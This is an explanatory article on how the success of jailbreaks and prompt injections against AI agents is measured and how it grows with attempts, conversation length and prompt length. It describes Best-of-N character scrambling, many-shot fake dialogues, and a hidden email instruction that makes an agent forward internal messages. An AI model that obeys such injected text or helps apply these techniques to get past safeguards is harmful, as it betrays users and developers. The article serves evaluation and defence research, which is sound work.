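# How attack success against AI agents grows with conversation length and attacker budget

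## What counts as an attack, a success and a budget

An attack on an AI agent is an attempt to make it do something its developer or user has forbidden, such as leaking private mail or moving money. Researchers measure how well agents resist with an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that succeed or of attack goals that are achieved. The rate depends heavily on the attacker's budget, because an agent that resists one message may comply when the attacker sends fifty or continues the conversation. It also depends on measurement choices, such as what counts as one attempt and who decides whether it succeeded.

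### Agents and their two adversaries

A chat model takes in text and writes text back. An AI agent is the same kind of model connected to tools, so it can search a mailbox, run a program or open a web page. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks that unfold over many steps, describes an agent's work as a repeating cycle in which the user gives an instruction and the agent calls a tool, reads the result the tool returns, and replies to the user. The agent can still see earlier rounds, and they affect what it does next.

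Text from outside enters this cycle through the user's instructions and through tool results, and a different attacker can exploit each. A jailbreak is an attack in which a malicious user gets the model to break its own safety rules. With an agent, the harm can be an action as well as a piece of writing. Indirect prompt injection comes from a third party who never talks to the agent and instead hides instructions in material that it will read for its user. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden text that tells the reader's agent to forward a month of internal messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, and when a user asks for a summary of their inbox, the agent reads the email and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as though the user had asked it to.

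The malicious user and the third party face very different limits. In the tests of *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), the malicious user may send a limited series of messages, while the third party may edit only one piece of untrusted content and cannot change the user's task. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) assumes a third party who cannot see the user's request, the developer's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt) or the defences. A malicious user can therefore keep talking to the agent much more easily than someone who plants text. The nearest equivalent for the third party is to plant several passages that the agent will reach one after another, as in the tests that Zhang, Xiao and colleagues built to train a defence in *CoER* (2026).

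Whoever the attacker is, the goal is one forbidden output or action. Agent benchmarks usually pair a goal with an innocent user task and call the pair a scenario, so each scenario counts as one goal. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes a scenario from AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated agent tasks, in which the user asks the agent to send a colleague a summary of an article and the attacker wants it to send that colleague a phishing link.

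### Queries, turns and attempts

A query is one input that the target model receives and answers. A turn is one attacker message and the target's reply, within a conversation the target remembers. An attempt is one complete try at a goal from a fresh start, however many turns it takes.

An attacker who opens four conversations and sends five messages in each makes four attempts of five turns, for a total of twenty queries. An attacker who sends twenty messages, each in a new conversation, also makes twenty queries, but in twenty attempts of one turn. A report that mentions only "twenty tries" doesn't distinguish these cases. They test different things, because the target has its earlier replies in context only in the first case.

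Retries can make the number of queries exceed the number of turns. Some interfaces let a user delete an exchange and send a different message from the same point. If the target refuses the third message and the attacker replaces it, the finished conversation may have five turns, but the attacker has used six queries, and the refusal is no longer in the target's context. Agents also complicate the count, because one instruction can trigger many tool calls, and the model runs again after each. Damianakis and Psounis count the whole agent run as one attempt.

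### Three ways to count successes

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that a published "attack success rate" is usually a share of goals, although the name suggests a share of attacks. They add that papers differ in how they use the results of individual attempts to decide whether a goal was achieved. In an invented example, an attacker has ten goals and makes ten attempts at each, a hundred in all.

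| Goal | Successful attempts out of ten | First success on attempt |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 7 |
| E | 1 | 10 |
| F to J | 0 each | none |

The ASR is 18% per attempt, since 18 of the 100 attempts worked, and 50% per goal, since at least one attempt worked for five of the ten goals. If every attempt was a five-turn conversation, a paper could also report 3.6% per query, which is 18 successes divided by 500 queries.

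ASR@N makes the number of attempts explicit. It is the share of goals that the attacker reaches at least once in N attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, define it as an expected value; for a finished set of results on K goals it comes to

$$\text{ASR@}N = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\max(s_{i,1},\dots,s_{i,N}),$$

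where $s_{i,j}$ is 1 if attempt j at goal i succeeded and 0 if it failed. In the table, ASR@1 is 20%, ASR@5 is 30% and ASR@10 is 50%. The figure can only rise with N, because a goal once reached stays reached.

ASR@1 (20%) and the per-attempt rate (18%) are close here because they estimate the same quantity when every goal gets the same number of attempts and the attacker learns nothing between them. The per-attempt rate is the less noisy estimate because it averages over all hundred attempts. If the attacker does learn from failures, only the first attempts can be used to estimate ASR@1, because later attempts are no longer equivalent to a first try.

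Anthropic reports both counts, and they differ as much in its real data as in the invented table. Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios (78%). A safety filter had passed most of those requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so these figures describe the product more than the new model. In 14 scenarios where the agent operated a desktop computer, 2 of 2,800 attempts (0.07%) succeeded, each in a different scenario, so 14% of the scenarios had a successful attack.

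Mixing the two counts produces false comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a 2023 paper that reported an ASR of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival, both against Meta's Llama 2. The 89% came from picking the best of 392 answers per goal, while the rival method got a single answer. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to a smaller Llama 2 model. They reached an ASR of 83% by drawing 50 answers per request at a high randomness setting. Llama 2 is an old model, and current models can be much harder to break. On a Gray Swan benchmark of indirect prompt injections, which are a different kind of attack, the ASR against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% after one attempt and 1.0% after 15, so the choice of N still changed the result tenfold.

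When an attack is a conversation, testers must also choose which replies can count as a success. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA-Auto*, a study of an attacker that holds its own conversations with the target, compute ASR@1 and ASR@10 from only the last reply of each conversation. They also give a looser figure that counts a success at any of the first ten turns. A stricter rule requires the same prompt to succeed repeatedly. *The Great Pretender* (2026) tests whether a successful jailbreak prompt works again when repeated, and finds that ASR can drop sharply as the required repeats go from one to ten, because prompts that worked once by luck no longer count. Requiring ten successes in ten tries would reduce the invented table's 50% to zero.

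### Who decides that an attempt worked

The judge is the person, program or model that decides whether each attempt succeeded. Attacks on agents are often easy to judge. In AgentDojo, a program inspects the simulated environment after the run to check whether the forbidden change was made. IPI Arena, an open benchmark with scenarios from a public attack competition, also needs a language model as judge, mostly to decide whether the agent hid the injection and its own harmful action from the user. An attack on an IPI Arena scenario succeeds only if it meets every criterion.

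Success is harder to judge when the output is text. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open models and scored the answers in several ways. One attack translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% under a keyword check, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% when a language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. Many of the "successes" were useless; of 50 final answers from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English. Two of the three models date from 2023 and have been replaced by newer ones, so neither percentage is a good guide to current systems, but the keyword check would count such useless answers as successes on any model.

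Judge errors shift the ASR in a way that simple algebra captures. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes. For single attempts, Chouldechova and colleagues show, the expected result is

$$E[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

In one example, two systems both have a true attack success rate (α) of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. One system scores 46% and the other 60%, because the judge errs in different directions on the two.

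Repeated attempts increase the effect of false passes, as Nguyen and colleagues warn. If a judge wrongly counts one refusal in a hundred as a success, and its errors are independent, then with 100 attempts per goal it will credit the attacker with about 63% of the goals even if the target always refuses. False passes also affect the attack itself when the attacker consults a judge after every turn and stops at the first "yes". Language-model judges vary from run to run, even at settings meant to remove randomness, so the conversation can end on a judge's error. Feng and colleagues found in the *SEMA-Auto* work that this inflates measured success, especially when the same judge also gives the final verdict.

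Even with a perfect judge, a measured success can be misleading if the goal was badly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "political activities" requests from an earlier jailbreak benchmark and found that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were plainly fine.

### What a budget limits

The attacker's budget is whatever the attacker may spend, and a test can cap it in several places:

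- Attempts per goal. Damianakis and Psounis allow 133 in the cheap version of their attack and 529 in the full one.
- Turns per conversation, together with a rule for stopping. The *SEMA-Auto* attacker ends the conversation when it believes it has succeeded, and needed 3.0 turns on average against DeepSeek-V4-Flash; the best attacker with a fixed script always used seven.
- Retries after a refusal, which use up queries without lengthening the remembered conversation.
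- Prompt length, meaning how much text fits in one message or one planted document.
- Computation, including any training of the attacker and the extra models that write or score candidate attacks.
- Time, either on the clock or in hours of human work.
- Accounts, since a provider that notices an attack can close the account behind it.

Leaving these unstated can reverse a ranking of attacks. Nguyen and colleagues compared two jailbreaks on Vicuna, one of the 2023 models they tested. An attack that keeps rewriting the request succeeded on 64% of goals, and one that wraps the request in layered fiction succeeded on 32%. The rewriting attack ran five parallel searches of up to five rounds each, while the fiction attack got one answer per goal. When the team cut the rewriting attack to a single search and gave the fiction attack five answers, the fiction attack succeeded on 66% of goals and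 the rewriting attack on 16%. Rankings can also reverse on newer models without any change to the attacks. In their work on repeated sampling, Feng and colleagues tested attacks against GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 model. They found that random changes to a prompt's surface did worse than a trained attack generator at one attempt but better at 15.

Attackers given the same number of attempts can also use different amounts of computation. Including training, the AutoPI attacker uses 0.6 GPU-seconds (seconds of work by one graphics processor) per attempt, compared with 2.9 to 14.5 for three competing attackers, which is why Damianakis and Psounis make their main comparison at equal computation.

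### What the attacker sees

An attacker needs some feedback to use a large budget well. In Damianakis and Psounis's tests, the attacker knows the user's task before its first attempt. After every attempt, it learns whether it reached the goal and gets a transcript of the agent's tool calls, their results and the visible replies. It cannot see the model's hidden reasoning, system prompt or weights. Few real attackers have this much information. Someone who plants text on a web page, for example, might learn only whether the stolen messages ever arrive. Anthropic similarly calls its own tests with Shade "deliberately permissive", because real attackers typically do not know the system they are targeting and each repeated attempt adds to the risk of detection.

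An attacker with no feedback can still repeat an attack or vary it at random, but cannot revise it based on the results. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters with a trained attacker that plants text at several points in one agent run. It succeeded in 38.75% of runs when it could see how the agent had reacted so far, and in 29.57% with the same number of injections but no feedback. It kept about three quarters of its success rate without feedback, presumably because it had already learned in training what tends to work.

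A static attack uses fixed text, whatever the target does. In the agent version that *PIPETTE* (2026) describes, the attacker places pre-written text in one pass and never queries the target. An adaptive attack changes based on how the target or its defences respond. The attacker can make changes between turns, between attempts, or beforehand, by writing around a known defence. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* uses this last case to separate adaptive attacks from static ones. A seven-turn script is still static if the attacker sends each turn regardless of the previous reply.

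Adaptive attacks generally succeed more often than fixed ones. Against an untrained 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, Zhang and colleagues found that fixed templates succeeded in 13.1% of runs and adaptive injections in 41.3%. Damianakis and Psounis report a wider gap. AgentDojo's standard injection text succeeded in 10.4% of scenarios on Qwen3.6-35B, while their adaptive attacker succeeded in more than 70% of AgentDojo's scenarios. However, the standard text had one attempt per scenario and the adaptive attacker had up to several hundred, so the gap reflects both better attacks and more attempts. To control for this in jailbreak tests, Nguyen and colleagues recommend sending the unmodified request as many times as the attack gets to try and seeing how much of the success rate remains.

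## Why repeated attempts succeed more often

A language model can answer the same message differently each time because it picks each word or word fragment at random from a weighted list of options. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If a model refuses a request 99% of the time, an attacker who can keep starting over will probably get an answer within a few hundred attempts. Other requests may never succeed. How fast the attack success rate grows with the number of attempts therefore depends on the mix of easier and harder requests.

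### From one goal to many

Suppose every attempt at a goal has the same chance p of succeeding, regardless of how the other attempts went. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The attacker therefore reaches the goal at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 1%, that chance is 9.6% after ten attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. The formula assumes that attempts are independent and p is constant, so it doesn't fit an attacker that learns from its failures.

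A test covers many goals, and ASR@N is the average of this expression over all K of them:

$$\text{ASR@}N=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[1-(1-p_i)^N\right].$$

Two tests with the same ASR@1 can have very different values of ASR@100. In one hypothetical test, each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, whatever the goal. In another, attempts always succeed on 1% of the goals and never on the rest. ASR@1 is 1% in both tests, but ASR@100 is 63% in the first and 1% in the second. The table also shows two cases in between.

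| Chance of success per attempt | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every goal | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 2% for half the goals, zero for the rest | 1% | 9.1% | 43% | 50% |
| Varies smoothly, with many goals near zero (a Beta distribution, α = 0.4, β = 39.6) | 1% | 8.7% | 40% | 73% |
| 100% for one goal in a hundred, zero for the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

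The first and last rows show the two extremes. For a given ASR@1, repetition helps the attacker most when all goals are equally hard, and it doesn't help at all when attempts at each goal either always succeed or always fail. If some goals get easier and others get harder by the same amount, ASR@1 stays the same, but the success rate over many attempts drops. The attacker would probably have achieved the easier goals eventually anyway, so it gains less on them than it loses on the harder ones.

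Real defences differ in this way too. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two defences on Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from 2024 that Google has since replaced, making 100 attempts at each of 100 attack goals. SAGE, which instructs the target model to assess each request before answering it, stopped 99.8% of attempts. LlamaGuard-3-8B, a separate classifier that screens requests, stopped 95.6%. The classifier let through about 22 times as many attempts as SAGE, but the number of goals on which at least one attempt succeeded was similar, at 10 with the classifier and 12 with SAGE. The classifier's failures must have clustered on a few goals, because if every attempt had a 4.4% chance of success, attackers would have achieved nearly all the goals within 100 attempts.

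Anthropic's Shade tests of Fable 5.1 also show that successful attacks cluster in some scenarios. In the coding tests, 9.26% of attempts succeeded. If all 40 scenarios had been equally hard to attack, each would have had at least one successful attack within 200 attempts, but nine had none.

A defence can also lower p without protecting many goals. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, SemanticSmooth, which paraphrases a request several times and takes a vote, cut the success rate per attempt on Llama-3.1-8B from 50% to 33%. The share of goals reached within 100 attempts fell by only two percentage points. The formula predicts this, since a goal with a 33% chance per attempt is almost as certain to be reached within 100 attempts as one with a 50% chance.

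### Best-of-N jailbreaking

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) describes an attack that relies almost entirely on repetition. The attacker takes a harmful request and randomly scrambles letters, switches capitals and alters characters, while keeping the request readable. The attacker sends the result, has GPT-4o judge whether the attack worked, and starts again with new random changes until an attempt succeeds or the budget runs out. Each attempt is a single query in a new conversation. The attacker needs no access to the model's internals and learns nothing from one attempt to the next.

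With up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 goals from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the attack reached 89% of the goals on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Sonnet, 100 attempts per goal reached 41%, compared with 0.6% when each request was sent once, unchanged. Versions that altered the look of text in images, or the speed and background noise of recorded speech, also worked. The image version reached 56% of the goals on GPT-4o with 7,200 attempts per goal.

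Hughes and colleagues found no pattern that set the successful random changes apart. When they resent text prompts that had already succeeded, they got a harmful answer only about 30% of the time at temperature 1. But the changes did add variety, and with 500 attempts per goal, altered text prompts achieved between 3.5 and 22 times as many goals as unaltered ones on the three models that the team highlights. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes nearly all of the model's own randomness, lowered the final ASR for text by between 0.7 and 27.7 points, depending on the model. Random wording can thus supply much of the variety that random sampling provides.

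OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced these 2024 models, but the attack still worked on at least one later model. In their study of Best-of-N sampling, Feng and colleagues used the same kind of text changes on GPT-4.1-mini, released in 2025. They achieved 92.6% of 159 HarmBench goals within 1,000 attempts according to one automated judge, and 88.6% according to another. Defences can lower the attack's success rate. Using random text changes, Zhang and colleagues achieved 89 of 100 goals in 100 attempts on an undefended Llama-3.1-8B, but only 16 when LlamaGuard-3 protected the model and three when SAGE did. None of these results covers the strongest models of 2026.

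Hughes and colleagues also fitted a curve to the growth of the ASR:

$$-\log(\text{ASR@}N)=aN^{-b}.$$

Here a and b are positive constants fitted separately for each model. When the ASR is high, the left side nearly equals 1 − ASR, the share of goals not yet achieved. Under this power law, that share shrinks by a constant factor each time the budget grows tenfold. If b is 0.3, for example, every tenfold increase halves it. The fitted b was similar for many of the models, but a varied a lot.

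Curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the attack success rate (ASR) at 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. The predictions were consistently too low for the models with the highest final ASRs.

### Why the average follows a power law

A power law is surprising because the formula for a single goal predicts a much faster decline. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N. This falls exponentially, with each further hundred attempts multiplying it by the same factor. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked the data from Best-of-N jailbreaking and found this exponential decline for individual goals, with the power law appearing only in the average across goals.

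The average failure rate falls more slowly than the exponential decline for each individual goal because the hardest goals remain. After N attempts at each goal, the attacker has achieved most goals whose per-attempt success chance p is well above 1/N and failed at most goals whose p is well below it, so the remaining goals are roughly those with p below 1/N. If the share of goals with p below a small value x is proportional to x^b, the share remaining after N attempts is roughly proportional to N^(−b), which is a power law. As N grows, the remaining goals are harder, so the average failure rate falls more slowly.

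Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b at large N if and only if the density of goals near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1). They found tails of about this shape in the jailbreak data and in data on small language models repeatedly attempting 128 mathematics problems. The effect is a general property of repeated trials on tasks of unequal difficulty.

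This also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception, with an ASR that rose faster than any power law. Attacks achieved every goal on that model within the sampling budget, so the test set contained no tail of nearly impossible goals to slow the rise in average ASR.

### Predicting a large budget from a small one

If the spread of difficulty determines the curve, a tester can estimate the spread from a modest number of attempts and calculate the rest. Feng and colleagues do this by assuming that the success chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Averaging (1 − p)^N over this distribution gives, for large N,

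$$\text{ASR@}N\approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The exponent α plays the part of b in the earlier law. A small α means that many goals have a success chance close to zero, so the ASR climbs slowly. A larger α means faster growth. (One sentence in the paper has this backwards, but the formula is clear.)

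To estimate α, the tester makes n attempts at every goal, counts the successes for each, and finds the values of α and β that make those counts most likely. The constant in front of N^(−α) then drops out if the tester compares two budgets. Dividing the surviving share at N by the surviving share at n leaves only (n/N)^α, which gives what Feng and colleagues call the anchored estimator:

$$\text{ASR@}N\approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

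If α is 0.4 and attackers have achieved 60% of their goals after 100 attempts, going to 1,000 attempts multiplies the remaining 40% by (0.1)^0.4, or about 0.40. That leaves about 16% of goals unachieved, so the predicted ASR@1,000 is about 84%. The prediction is fairly sensitive to α, and would be 75% with α = 0.2 and 90% with α = 0.6. A tester can also solve the formula for the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen ASR.

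Feng and colleagues tested the estimator on every combination of three attacks, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. They used 100 attempts per goal to predict ASR@1,000, then compared the predictions with the ASR measured at 1,000. The average error was 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 points for a simpler method that puts each goal's observed success rate into the single-goal formula as its true p. The simpler method gives a goal with no successes in 100 attempts a p of zero, so it predicts that attacks on that goal will never succeed. But if the true p were 3%, an attacker would still have about a 5% chance of failing 100 times in a row, and would almost certainly succeed within 1,000 attempts.

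The Beta model has the opposite weakness, since it assumes that the attacker eventually achieves every goal. Some goals may be impossible, for instance because a filter always blocks them. Feng and colleagues extend the model so that a fraction π of goals has p = 0 and the ASR levels off at 1 − π. No finite number of failures can show whether a particular goal belongs to that group or is just very hard. The fitted α applies only to the combination of goals, attacker, target and judge that produced it. The choice of goals within one benchmark matters less. Fitting the model to 80 of the 159 goals raised the average error only from 1.7 to 2.1 points, though with 40 goals it reached 2.9.

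Different values of α also explain why random text changes overtook the trained attack generator on GPT-4.1-mini by N = 15. Between 200 and 1,000 attempts, the generator's success rate rose from 66.9% to 75.2% of goals, while that of random changes rose from 83.3% to 92.6%. These figures imply an α of roughly 0.2 for the generator and 0.5 for random changes. The generator apparently achieves some goals quickly and hardly ever achieves the rest, while random changes keep succeeding on new goals. Comparing the two at one attempt would have made the generator look like the stronger attack, although random changes are more effective for a persistent attacker.

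### The dispute over the curve's shape

Two papers from 2026, which tested rather different things, disagree with a simple power law and with each other. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) reports that a strong attack changes the growth from polynomial (a power law) to exponential. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) finds that the exponent keeps drifting upwards as N grows, and attributes the exponential part to test sets with too few goals.

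| Work | Growth in the ASR | Models | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halder and colleagues | Power law without attack text; crosses over to exponential when the attack text is strong | Llama and OLMo models, plus one they call GPT-Turbo-4.5 | Plain requests, GCG and AutoDAN |
| Biroli | Power law whose exponent rises with N; exponential only once the hardest goal dominates | Five open Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 9 billion parameters | Mostly random noise in the model's internal representation of the prompt; some random character changes |

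GCG uses a model's gradients to find an odd-looking string that makes the model more likely to comply. AutoDAN evolves its attack text with a genetic algorithm. Halder and colleagues call the added text a "prompt injection", but it is part of the user's own request, so these attacks are jailbreaks in the sense used here. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* reports that the main trends held for models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and on two sets of harmful requests.

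Their law for the surviving share of goals under a strong attack is

$$1-\text{ASR@}N\approx C\,N^{-\nu}e^{-\mu N},$$

where C, ν and μ are constants. If μ is zero, this is the ordinary power law. The value of μ depends on how safe the safest cases are. When some goals are arbitrarily close to impossible, they hold the average back and μ is zero. A strong attack, on this account, gives even the hardest goals some minimum chance of falling, and that makes μ positive. If the minimum is 1% per attempt, the exponential factor is still about 0.9 after ten attempts, so a tester would hardly notice it. By 1,000 attempts it has shrunk to less than 0.0001 and wiped out nearly all the survivors. Halder and colleagues saw the faster decline in Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from 2024. GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to a power law even under attack, which they put down to its stronger safety training.

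Biroli starts from a picture borrowed from the physics of glass, in which particles must jump over barriers to escape from traps. Each goal has a fixed barrier B, and each random change to the prompt adds another barrier h of random height. The chance of a harmful answer is then

$$p=e^{-B-h/T},$$

capped at 1, where T is the temperature setting. Five numbers describe how the barriers vary for a given model. In this trap model, the success chances have fewer extremely hard goals than any power law would require, so the exponent creeps up with the logarithm of N. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000.

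The exponential part arises because the list of goals is limited. Eventually only the hardest goal is left, and the average follows that goal's exponential curve. To test this, Biroli drew random subsets of the 400 goals and plotted a curve for each. As expected, small subsets broke away from the general trend earlier than large ones. The explanation also fits the earlier exception of Llama 3 8B, where the attacker had run out of unbroken goals.

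The finite-list explanation could also account for the results of Halder and colleagues. On any finite list where every goal is breakable, the curve must eventually become exponential, and a stronger attack makes this happen at a smaller budget by making the hardest goal easier. But Biroli didn't test GCG or AutoDAN, and says the trap model doesn't describe iterative attacks like these. Repeating the subset test with them would show whether the crossover moves to larger budgets as the list of goals grows. If it didn't move, Halder and colleagues would probably be right that strong attacks remove the tail of hard goals altogether.

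The drifting exponent matters more for forecasts than the crossover does. Biroli fitted several models to results from at most 100 altered prompts per goal, then predicted the surviving share at up to 10,000 prompts. On two Qwen models, the trap model's predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta model. If the exponent rises, forecasts that hold it fixed will be too low, and the other studies show signs of this. In Feng and colleagues' main test, nine of the 12 predictions were below the measured ASR. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were also too low for the models that were easiest to break. These shortfalls are mostly small when forecasting over a tenfold increase in attempts, but extrapolating over a hundredfold increase is much riskier.

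### When a new draw is not a new attempt

All of these formulas assume that N attempts can turn out in N different ways. Zhang and colleagues found that this did not hold for some of their own attempts. One of their attacks always rewrites a request as the same code-completion task, and they had set the target model to temperature zero with a fixed random seed. The model therefore received the same prompt 100 times, and its answers varied only through small numerical effects of how the server grouped its work. The 100 attempts were in effect one attempt repeated, but nobody could have spotted this by reading the stored answers, because each one was genuine. The team raised the temperature to 1 and ran the whole experiment again.

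As a simple check, they suggest counting the distinct answers for each goal and dividing by N. After the repair, the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00 in their main tests. A low ratio is worth investigating, but it doesn't always indicate a problem, because a filter that blocks every attempt will return the same stock refusal each time.

With genuinely different attempts on record, a tester can calculate ASR@N without depending on the order in which they happened. If k of M recorded attempts at a goal succeeded, the chance that N of them chosen at random include a success is

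$$1-\binom{M-k}{N}\Big/\binom{M}{N}.$$

In the previous section's invented table of ten goals, ASR@5 was 30% when counted in the original order, but it is 38% when averaged over all possible orders.

Whether an attempt counts as new also depends on the defence. If a classifier such as LlamaGuard-3 always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, a prompt that gets past it once will do so every time, but resending a blocked prompt won't help. On Llama-3.1-8B, sending 100 copies of one code-encoded prompt per goal succeeded on 13 of 100 goals. When Zhang and colleagues paraphrased the request before encoding it, so that every prompt was different, the attack succeeded on 57.

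SAGE failed in another way. The target model assesses the request and answers it in a single response, so each attempt samples the safety decision again, and repeating an identical prompt can be enough to get past it. Repeating a fixed code-encoded prompt reached 67 goals, and varying it brought the total only to 74, a difference that could be due to chance. Repeating the plain request reached only seven, so the attack depended heavily on the encoding. In a later run, setting the temperature to zero cut the number of goals reached against SAGE from 59 to 16, but only from 96 to 83 against an undefended model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a separate, deterministic check should do the screening, though they didn't measure how much this would slow responses or how many harmless requests it would refuse.

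Repeating an altered prompt has limited value even without a defence. In Biroli's model, another answer to the same altered prompt at first helps the attacker as much as a new alteration, but further answers then help less and less. Based on the fitted values, this decline begins at roughly two to 15 answers per prompt, depending on which of four instruction-tuned models is the target.

### How judge errors add up

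Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge wrongly passes 1% of failures at random, an unreachable goal appears to have a p of 1%, which explains the 63% false success rate after 100 attempts in the previous section. To keep that rate below 5%, the judge could wrongly pass only about one failure in 2,000, or about one in 195,000 with 10,000 attempts per goal.

The 63% figure is the worst case for a 1% error rate, for the same reason that equally hard goals were the best case for the attacker. If the judge errs only on the same 1% of goals every time, false successes stay at 1% however long the test runs. Real judges fall between these two cases, making some mistakes at random and repeating others.

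Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which two judges disagree more as the number of attempts increases. The researchers sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a 2023 model that Meta has since replaced. With one answer per request, both a keyword check and a language-model judge found no successes. With 100 answers per request, the keyword check counted all 50 requests as successes, while the language-model judge counted 25. Some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

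Such errors can also distort the shape of the curve. If the false-positive rate is the same for every goal, every goal has a minimum chance of "success", which is the condition for exponential growth in the law of Halder and colleagues. A crossover could therefore come from the judge alone. In Biroli's data, a lenient judge called Granite flagged 4.4% of answers as harmful, while the stricter HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3%. A human check of answers from one Qwen model confirmed only 14% of Granite's flags, compared with 79% of the classifier's. On that model, Granite had counted even the hardest goal as achieved within a few hundred attempts, while under the classifier some goals had not been achieved after 10,000. The main finding still holds, since the exponent also drifted upwards under the classifier, but the ASRs measured with Granite are far too high to be reliable.

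*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* is less likely to overstate success, because Hughes and colleagues read every answer their judge flagged and removed the false positives. It probably understates success instead, because the attack stopped at a flagged answer, so a goal with a false positive could count as a failure without having used its full budget. They say this is why the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 flatten at high N.

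Studies that rely on automated judges alone may overstate Best-of-N's success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with human labels for 6,642 answers from four open models, and finds that false positives inflate Best-of-N's results more than those of other attacks. The judges' average accuracy was only slightly better than chance. However, people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which excludes the many obvious refusals that any judge would get right. The accuracy figure therefore describes difficult cases, but a long search for a single success will tend to turn up such cases.

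One remedy is to correct the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that humans confirm. Another, which *The Great Pretender* proposes, is to judge each answer several times and count a success only if every verdict is positive. If a judge's mistakes are random, requiring two positive verdicts cuts a 1% false-positive rate to 0.01%, and the share of unreachable goals falsely counted as successes after 100 attempts falls from 63% to 1%. But the judge also misses more real successes, since one that recognises 90% of them in a single verdict will recognise only 81% twice in a row.

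Asking the same judge again doesn't catch mistakes it makes every time, so a second judge of a different kind is a useful check. In Biroli's audit, humans agreed with 88% of the flags both judges raised. They also found harm in 3% of the answers both judges passed.

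## How long prompts of invented dialogue weaken refusals

An attacker can also make a single prompt longer. In many-shot jailbreaking, one prompt contains up to hundreds of invented exchanges in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant provides it. The real request comes last, and the model often continues the pattern by answering it. For the Anthropic-led study *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) generated the exchanges with a model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. They shuffled the exchanges, formatted them as a dialogue and sent the whole text as one query.

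The prompt looks like a long conversation, but the target wrote none of the earlier replies, so it had no chance to refuse along the way, as it could at every turn of a real conversation. The attack takes one query and one turn, but it works best when the attacker can supply the earlier "assistant" turns separately. Developers who use a model's programming interface (API) can often do this, while users of apps such as ChatGPT can only paste the dialogue into a message as ordinary text.

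### Learning from the prompt

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. Given a list of English words with their French translations, a model will usually translate the next word without being told to. Anil and colleagues think many-shot jailbreaking works the same way, with compliance as the task. On six ordinary question-answering datasets, they found that performance improved with the number of examples along the same kind of curve as the attack. If the same mechanism causes both, the weakness will be hard to remove without damaging a useful ability.

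The curve is a power law in n, the number of examples:

$$-E[\log P(\text{harmful answer}\mid n\text{ examples})]=Cn^{-\alpha}+K.$$

The left side is the average negative log-likelihood of a particular harmful answer, which is lower when the answer is more likely. C sets its starting level, α sets how fast it falls as examples are added, and K is its floor. This power law describes how likely a harmful answer is in a single attempt, whereas the one in the previous section described the goals still not achieved after many fresh attempts.

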